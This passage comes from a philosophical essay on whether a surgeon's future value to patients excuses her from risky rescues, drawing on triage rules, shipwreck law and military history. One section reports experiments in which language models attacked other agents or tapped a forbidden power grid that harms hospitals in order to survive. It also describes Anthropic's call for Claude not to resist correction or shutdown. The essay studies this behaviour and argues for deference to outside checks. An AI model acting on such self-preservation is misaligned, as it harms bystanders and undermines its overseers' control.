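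This gives the surgeon a reason not to drown the stranger, whether or not saving a thousand lives could justify it. If she concludes that she may push him under, she is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. She might object that we have stipulated that her patients will live if she does. Yudkowsky answers that no human being could ever know such a thing.

His argument is harder to apply when she only stays on the bank, because it isn't clear that she is breaking a rule. Staying does seem to fit the pattern, since she says she is doing it for her patients and it also keeps her safe. But swimming out can fit it too, because a rescuer who believes she is acting for the stranger may also win a medal and her neighbours' admiration. She should therefore be suspicious of her reasons for either choice, but more suspicious of her reasons for staying, because her life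 is presumably worth more to her than a medal.

A rule requiring her to attempt every rescue would be far too strict. A more modest rule would only forbid her from using her own importance as an excuse. She would then be exactly as free to decline a rescue as the retired clerk.

Another reason to keep a rule when breaking it seems to do more good is that the gain may exist only because people expect the rule to be kept. LessWrong's entry on the *ethical injunction* gives the example of a murderer who will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep quiet. If priests reported murderers, murderers would stop confessing, and priests would have no confessions to report.

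A climber who ropes himself to the surgeon is in a similar position. He does so because he trusts her not to cut him loose for the sake of her patients, and he would climb with someone else if he thought she might. The man in the river did not get into danger by relying on her, so this argument does not apply to him.

### If she may be wrong about herself

Suppose someone who knows many surgeons hears her claim that V is 1,000. He thinks there is a 10% chance that she is right, a 70% chance that V is only 5, and a 20% chance that she will cause a net loss of 500 lives, perhaps by championing an operation that kills more patients than it cures. These invented odds show how much such doubts can matter.

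| Possibility | Chance | V | Chance × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is right about herself | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| She will do a little good | 70% | 5 | 3.5 |
| She will do net harm | 20% | −500 | −100 |
| Expected V | | | 3.5 |

The break-even risk is 0.9 ÷ 4.5, or 20%, by his estimate and 0.09% by hers. So if the swim carries a 1% risk, she thinks she should obviously stay on the bank, but he thinks she should obviously go.

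Most of the difference comes from the chance that she will do harm. If he were sure she would do at least a little good, and gave her a 10% chance of a V of 1,000 and a 90% chance of a V of 5, the expected V would be 104.5 and the break-even risk would be about 0.85%. She should then still stay ashore, even though he thinks she is very probably wrong about herself.

His answer is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If he lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 19% and raises the chance of a little good by one percentage point, the break-even risk falls to about 9%. If he raises the chance of harm to 21% instead, V becomes negative, and she should go in however dangerous the river is.

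That last result seems absurd, partly because there are much better ways to deal with a dangerous surgeon than letting her drown. The hospital could review her results and stop her operating. If it did so before she caused any deaths, the harmful possibility would contribute about zero instead of −100. V would then be 103.5, the break-even risk would be about 0.86%, and she should stay on the bank after all.

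So a surgeon who argues that her survival matters should welcome other people's checks on her work. If she resists them, her mistakes are more likely to go on killing people, which weakens her case for staying out of the river.

### What a reliable surgeon loses by deferring

The surgeon can reply that these doubts are about other people. If she really will save a thousand patients, then swimming out at a 1% risk loses 9.11 lives on average, whatever anyone thinks of her. If she deferred to someone who knows her less well than she knows herself, she would be sacrificing patients because of what he doesn't know.

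Suppose a hundred surgeons each claim that their survival is worth 1,000 other lives, and ten of them are right. If all hundred swim out to save strangers, each at a 1% risk of drowning, they save 90 people and on average one surgeon drowns, for an expected loss of 4.5 lives. That is much better than having all hundred stay ashore. But the ten whose claims are true lose 91 lives between them by going. If we could tell which ten they were, we could keep them ashore and save those lives as well.

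If we stipulate that she is reliable and knows it, she has no reason to defer. But it is harder to believe that she knows it than that she is reliable. If the other ninety feel as certain as she does, her certainty doesn't show that she is one of the ten, so she needs evidence that the others would be unlikely to have.

An audit of her results might provide it. Suppose a surgeon who is right about herself would pass 90% of the time, one who will do only a little good 20%, and a harmful one 5%. If she passes, the chance that she is right rises from 10% to about 38%, and the chance that she is harmful falls to about 4%. V becomes about 357 and the break-even risk falls to 0.25%, so she should stay on the bank.

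The audit has to be good at catching harmful surgeons as well as mediocre ones. If a harmful surgeon would also pass 90% of the time, perhaps because the damage from an operation takes years to appear, then V is only about 1.7 after a pass. The break-even risk would be 33%, higher than before the audit.

An agent's personality would give us little evidence of whether she overrates her own morality. In Tappin and McKay's data, people with low self-esteem were no less likely than others to do so. Ding and Sugiura (2024), in *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, note that researchers had found no trait linked to this tendency, although they hadn't tested a very wide range of traits.

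We could learn more from how she treats her life on other occasions. If V is 1,000, a mountain climb with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing her carries an expected loss of a tenth of a life. If she climbs every summer but refuses to rescue a drowning man because, she says, her patients need her, we should doubt either her estimate or her motive.

We could also ask whether the agent would excuse the same choice in a rival who would do as much good, or whether she has ever accepted a judgment of her importance that went against her. Favorable answers would not prove that she is reliable, but they would be hard to fake for someone who only wanted an excuse.

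### Artificial agents whose values nobody can check

Yudkowsky allowed that other kinds of minds might be able to trust reasoning that human beings should distrust. An artificial agent may not have inherited our ancestors' habit of serving themselves while believing they were serving others. But people design these agents and train them largely on human writing, so the agents may pick up human faults or develop new ones. Nobody can give the assurance about a real system that Asimov gave his readers about the Machines.

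The AI company Anthropic sides with those who doubt an agent's judgment of its own importance. In the constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude language models, the company asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, even if Claude is confident that resisting would do more good. Claude may object and may decline to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't deceive people or try to escape their control.

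Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI's values well enough to know when to trust its confidence. Claude's training may have gone wrong in ways it can't detect. Anthropic accepts that an AI with good values will sometimes do less good by deferring, which is the same loss that the ten reliable surgeons suffer. As with the hospital's review, accepting correction also limits the damage if the agent turns out to be harmful, which gives people more reason to keep it running.

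Anthropic encourages Claude to think afresh about what memory and survival mean for something like itself, without assuming that human attitudes to death apply. The future-benefit argument would often give Claude little reason to protect itself anyway, because many copies of a model can run at once, and shutting down one may lose almost none of the good the model would have done.

### Experiments on language models

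Several groups have tested what language models do when their survival in a simulation conflicts with something else. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* In one experiment, two agents were running out of energy and there was no more to find. Each could share its energy with the other or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83%.

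When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%. They don't state the number of trials, but the averages and spreads they report are consistent with six per condition. If so, attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always tried when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried every time in both cases. Masumori and Ikegami treat refusal as a possible safety problem because the agent abandons its task, but under almost any view of self-sacrifice, a person may refuse to die for treasure.

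Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, made the harm to others more explicit. They ran 570 simulations with 11 models. In each simulation, four copies of one model had to keep themselves powered for 13 turns. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, and they were warned in their instructions that tapping the grid would harm people by taking power from hospitals and homes.

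Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times per simulation when power was scarce, and about 20 times even when its copies started with enough to survive. Neither a need to stay alive nor any good the copies would do later can explain those 20 taps.

The experiment closest to the surgeon's choice is in *ABHBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026), which had 12 models play scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In one scene, the model plays Markus, who leads an android freedom movement. Armed guards are coming, and Markus can either help his injured companion Simon or flee. The researchers sampled each decision at least 118 times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 always helped Simon, and Mistral Small 3.1 always fled.

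In a sample of its reasoning, Mistral argued that helping Simon would endanger the whole team and its mission, much like the surgeon's argument about her patients. Claude also considered the team and the mission, but argued that a leader who abandoned Simon would show the others that some of them were expendable, and that Simon might reveal the movement's secrets if the guards caught him. In a later choice, Claude refused to kill Simon to protect those secrets.

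Li and colleagues credit an android with self-preservation whenever it protects itself, whatever its reason, so their scores can't distinguish self-weighting from selfishness. The scene also doesn't specify how likely Markus is to die or how many others he would save if he lived.

A model's answer to a written dilemma may be poor evidence of what it would do in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues also asked the models whether they would shoot another android to obtain information that could protect people. Nine of the 12 models answered significantly differently in a written version than in the game. GPT-4.1 mini always chose to fire in the written version and never in the game.

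These three studies test whether models would accept harm or loss to others in order to survive, but they don't address whether future benefit could justify that choice. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for models released in 2026. To test the surgeon's question, researchers would have to tell a model how many people it would save later, vary that number and the risk, and see whether its choice changed. They could then test the outsider's doubt by telling the model that its estimate of its own importance might be wrong.

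## How armies, ships and hospitals protect the people others depend on

The surgeon on the riverbank has nobody to check her estimate of her own importance. Generals, sailors and nurses can often rely on rules that armies, courts and hospitals have made about whom to protect for the sake of other people. Nobody wrote those rules for a surgeon watching a stranger drown, but they show how much protection people have been willing to give, and on what terms.

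### Generals

The Athenian general Iphicrates compared an army to a body, with the light troops as its hands, the cavalry as its feet, the heavy infantry as its chest and the general as its head. Plutarch, in *Life of Pelopidas*, concluded that a general who takes needless risks neglects everyone whose safety depends on him. When a seer begged the Spartan commander Callicratidas to be careful because the sacrifices foretold his death, Callicratidas replied that Sparta did not depend on one man. Plutarch thought him a great man but considered this a bad answer, because a commander, unlike a soldier under orders, is responsible for the safety of the whole army.

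They may have been talking about different things. Sparta could probably find another commander within a few months, but the men about to fight under Callicratidas could not find one in the middle of a battle.

A general is important partly because of what his men believe about him. In *The General (Strategikos)*, a Greek manual from the first century AD, Onasander advised commanders to shout during a battle that the enemy's general was dead, whether or not it was true. He thought their own men would fight harder, and the enemy would lose heart and might even run. If a false report can do that, an army whose general really dies loses its confidence as well as his judgement.

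It is hard to tell how often a general's death lost a battle. Greek commanders mostly died when their army was already losing or while chasing a beaten enemy, so the defeat may often have caused the death.

Plutarch thought that everyone's first care should be to protect themselves, especially if they govern a city or command an army. He pointed out that Greek lawgivers punished a man who threw away his shield, but not one who threw away his sword. Still, he thought that a general who could greatly help the whole cause by exposing himself should do so, and ignore people who say that a good general ought to die of old age. Plutarch excused a general from fighting like a common soldier only when success would gain little and his death would ruin everything.

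Soldiers also follow leaders who share their danger. When Xenophon led Greek mercenaries in Thrace, he got off his horse to advance with the infantry. The Thracian prince Seuthes asked him why, and Xenophon said the men would run faster and more willingly if he led them on foot. A commander who left the front to get a better view could start a panic, because his men might think he was running away.

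The Byzantines inherited a tradition of military writing that, according to *The Ideal of the Roman General in Byzantium* (2024), went back to the fourth century BC. One of their tenth-century manuals told the general to bear more hardship than anyone else and take less of the gains. The hardships were mostly cold, hunger and lack of sleep, which a general can share without much risk of leaving his army leaderless. But the manual also told him to look fearless when his troops were afraid.

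Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose a general raises his army's chance of winning by ten percentage points by going to the front. He has a 5% chance of being killed there, and his death would lower the army's chance by 40 points. The danger therefore lowers the army's chance by two points on average, which is less than the ten he adds, so he should go. If his presence would add only one point, he should stay back.

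In both cases the general is asking what his army needs. The surgeon's swim would not help her patients, so she doesn't have the general's reason for going into danger. But she also can't claim that armies excuse their leaders from all danger.

### The sailors of the *William Brown*

In 1841 the American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg 250 miles from land. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)* recounts, the captain, the entire crew and about half the passengers escaped in two boats, and 31 passengers went down with the ship. About a day later, in heavy rain and a rough sea, the crew of the leaking, overloaded longboat threw 16 passengers but no sailors overboard. The next morning a passing ship rescued everyone who was left. Alexander Holmes, the only one of these crewmen the authorities could find in Philadelphia, stood trial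 for manslaughter.

In *United States v. Holmes*, the prosecution argued that a sailor is paid to face the dangers of the sea and must protect the passengers even if he dies doing so. Holmes's lawyers answered that the wreck had ended his duties as a sailor and left him with the same right to live as anyone else.

Justice Henry Baldwin largely agreed with the prosecution. He told the jury that two people who owe each other no special duty may struggle for the only means of safety, so two sailors may fight over a plank that will hold only one of them. But a sailor may not take the plank from a passenger. Baldwin based his rule on what the two people owed each other, whereas in Hecato's shipwreck the plank went to the wise man whose life mattered more.

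Baldwin made one exception: the captain and enough seamen to navigate the boat had to survive, because otherwise everyone would die. Any sailors beyond that number had no right to save themselves by sacrificing passengers. If a lifeboat has nine sailors and needs six, Baldwin's rule protects only six, even if the other three are just as skilled.

This is close to the future-benefit view, since Baldwin protected the six sailors for the sake of the people they would save. A passenger who took the sixth sailor's place would drown with everyone else, so he loses nothing by letting the sailor keep it. The surgeon's case differs in an important way because the man in the river would probably live if the surgeon swam out to him. If the surgeon stays ashore, the man gives up his life for people in a hospital he may never have visited.

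Baldwin said that when there is time to choose, people in equal positions should draw lots. He exempted only those whose skills were needed to bring the boat in, and made no exception for passengers who had people waiting for them on shore. Nobody asked him about a surgeon, but one among the passengers would apparently have had no special protection.

Baldwin also refused to let the sailors decide whether the killings were necessary. He said that "no man may pass upon his own conduct" when other people's lives are at stake. If the sailors could sacrifice passengers merely because they thought it necessary, the passengers could sacrifice sailors on the same grounds, and there might be ten times as many passengers. This argument applies even when everyone judges honestly, because people will still disagree about whose death is necessary, and the larger group will then get its way.

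The jury took about 16 hours to convict Holmes and recommended mercy. Baldwin sentenced him to six months in prison and a $20 fine. Unlike the judges who later tried Dudley and Stephens, he accepted that necessity can sometimes justify killing an innocent person. The surgeon needs much less justification than someone who kills, because she only wants to stay on the bank. So Baldwin's ruling doesn't imply that she is wrong to stay there, but his exception for needed sailors doesn't cover her either.

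### Nurses and ventilators

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wrote rules for deciding who should get a ventilator if there were too few. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania gave health workers priority in the initial scoring of patients. Colorado and Oklahoma gave priority to health workers and other essential personnel only to break ties.

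The argument from future patients is that a nurse who recovers can go back to work and save other people. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* also reports the objection that a health worker who falls ill in a pandemic is unlikely to recover in time to help with it.

That objection matters less if the priority only breaks ties. Suppose a nurse and a bus driver would both die without a ventilator, and each has a 50% chance of surviving with one. If the nurse survives, she has a 20% chance of returning to work before the emergency ends and saving three people whom nobody else could treat. Her survival is worth 1.6 lives (1 + 0.2 × 3), so giving her the ventilator saves 0.8 expected lives, while giving it to the driver saves 0.5. Even a very small chance that she returns in time would break the tie in her favour.

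If the driver had a 70% chance of surviving, giving the nurse the ventilator would still save slightly more expected lives, 0.8 compared with 0.7. But if her chance of returning in time were only 10%, giving it to her would save 0.65 expected lives, and the hospital should give it to the driver. Giving staff priority in the initial scoring can therefore lead to more deaths if the hospital overestimates how quickly they will recover.

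In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, participants were moderately willing to use health workers' exposure to the virus as a tie-breaker, mainly because they hoped those workers would save more patients later. One Ontario participant accepted that nobody could guarantee this, but preferred to take the chance because nurses and doctors were already in short supply. Participants gave little support to prioritizing health workers as a form of thanks.

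Gratitude seems to have counted for more elsewhere. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, a review of such consultations, found support for reciprocity or solidarity in 30% of them. On this view, health workers deserve something in return for taking unusual risks for everyone else. A nurse who caught the virus at work and will never work again has a claim of this kind, even though her V is zero. The surgeon has run no risk for the man in the river, and her claim rests entirely on what she will do later.

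The objection about timing makes sense only if hospitals ignore most of what a recovered nurse will do, since she may be too late for this emergency and still work for another twenty years. Hospitals ignore those years partly because she can be replaced. A hospital can't train new nurses in the middle of an emergency, but it can afterwards, so fewer lives depend on her in later years. Hospitals may also leave those years out deliberately, because if they counted what patients will do over twenty years, they would have to compare the nurse with a medical researcher, a road engineer and a man who gives half his salary to charity.

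### How far the category stretches

Hospitals have trouble keeping the category small even without looking that far ahead. *Simulating crisis triage* compares rules from Canada, Pennsylvania and the University of California. The rules include a warning that "instrumental value" is subjective and easily lets in judgements of social worth. They also include a proposal to extend priority from frontline clinicians to everyone in an essential job with a high risk of infection, such as grocery workers, bus drivers and food service workers. That proposal would again give the bus driver the same priority as the nurse.

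*Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a guide for neurosurgeons, says that doctors generally shouldn't choose patients by their usefulness to society, partly because doctors aren't well equipped to judge it and partly because doing so could be especially unfair to disabled and chronically ill people. It then makes an exception for health workers and suggests another for people responsible for someone else's long-term care. Each exception is reasonable on its own, but one can lead to another. A parent of small children could make much the same case as a carer, and soon the hospital would be judging most of its patients by who depends on them.

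The guide gives two reasons for prioritizing health workers besides the patients they could later treat. Health workers may stay away from work if they can't expect treatment when they fall ill, and infected staff may spread the disease to many patients. Kamm's worry about counting indirect benefits applies to these reasons too, since a dying patient could complain that he lost the ventilator because someone else was more useful.

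The argument from future patients fits vaccines better than ventilators, because a vaccinated nurse can go on working while a nurse on a ventilator has to recover before she can help anyone. *Queue questions* lists several reasons for vaccinating frontline staff early: it would keep an essential service running, it would protect vulnerable patients from infection, and the staff themselves may be at greater risk and may deserve some compensation for the burdens they have accepted. Someone could reject the argument from future patients and still support early vaccination for one of the other reasons, so wide support for giving health workers priority doesn't show wide support for the surgeon's argument.

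### Reach or throw before going in

Water-safety instructors teach a rule that seems to support the surgeon more directly. Bystanders should try to reach a drowning person with a pole or branch, or throw a rope or something that floats, before they consider getting into the water. Many instructors tell people without rescue training not to go in at all.

The reason is that a failed rescue leaves the emergency services with two people to find instead of one, not that the rescuer's life is worth more. People who are drowning may grab whoever reaches them and push them under, and a bystander who swims well in a pool may not last long in a cold river.

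The retired clerk, whose V is zero, should follow the rule. Suppose throwing a rope has a 50% chance of saving the man, while swimming out has a 60% chance of saving him but a 15% chance of drowning the clerk. The rope saves 0.5 expected lives and the swim saves a net 0.45, so the clerk should throw the rope, even though the man's own chance would be better if the clerk swam. If there is no rope and the current is so strong that the swim has only a 10% chance of success, the clerk should call for help and stay out, because he is more likely to drown than to save anyone.

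Some rescuers die, as some of the Carnegie medallists did. But to know how dangerous an ordinary attempt is, we would need to count the rescuers who came out of the water safely as well as those who drowned, and few rescuers who survive have any reason to report the attempt.

The rule is a weaker reason for the surgeon to stay ashore than it may seem. On the figures we have been using, she has a 90% chance of saving the man and a 1% chance of drowning, so she is a much better rescuer than the person the instructors are worried about. If there is a rope, she should throw it first. If there isn't, she can't justify staying ashore as the clerk can, by pointing to the danger and the poor odds of success. She would have to appeal to her patients' need for her.

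Rescue services send in the people who are best at rescuing. A trained lifeguard may expect to save many more lives than a clerk, but she is the one who goes into the water. The training that makes her future more valuable to other people also makes her rescue attempt more likely to succeed. Beaches employ lifeguards to make rescues, and the best ones could not do that if they were kept out of the water for their own protection.

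### Whether the surgeon qualifies

The needed sailor and the nurse each have a defined role, and other people can check that someone will soon depend on them. Their privileges are limited, and they don't decide alone that they deserve them. A general is in a similar position, although he usually has to judge for himself when to go forward.

The surgeon is out for a walk, away from the hospital where she has a defined role. That may not matter much, since a nurse who caught the virus on holiday would be just as useful when she recovered. It matters more that most of the surgeon's patients haven't fallen ill yet. She saves about 40 people a year. If we count only those she would save in the next month, her V is a little over three and her break-even risk is about 21%, so she should swim at a 1% risk. That answer changes only if we count the patients she would save over more than about two years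 and three months. The rules for lifeboats and ventilators cover much shorter periods.

She does better on the limits of the privilege, at least for a single rescue, because she isn't asking for the last ventilator or taking anyone's plank. But if she follows the future-benefit view, she will refuse every rescue like this one, at a 1% risk, until a little over two years before she retires. That exemption is much larger than the one Baldwin gave his sailors, and unless her hospital agreed to it beforehand, only she has approved it.

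A defender of the future-benefit view can say that these conditions are only safeguards. Courts and hospitals look for a need that is near and can be checked because they can't trust people's claims about the next twenty-five years. If we stipulate that the surgeon will save a thousand people, the safeguards are unnecessary. This may be right, but we can't tell from the rules alone. Baldwin would have called for drawing lots whether he ignored a passenger's patients because he couldn't verify them or because he thought a person in the boat had no duty to die for people outside it.

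The surgeon could meet all the conditions in a different situation. Suppose a flood has cut off her town, she is the only surgeon there, and a hundred injured people will die this week unless she operates. The official in charge of the relief effort has seen the list of patients and has told her to stay out of the water until help arrives. Even if we ignore the people she would save in later years, her V is now 100 and her break-even risk is about 0.89%, so she should not swim out at a 1% risk. If a helicopter then brings in enough surgeons to treat everyone on the list, the official should withdraw the order. She would then be in the same position as any other strong swimmer in the town, even though she could still expect to save a thousand people before she retired.
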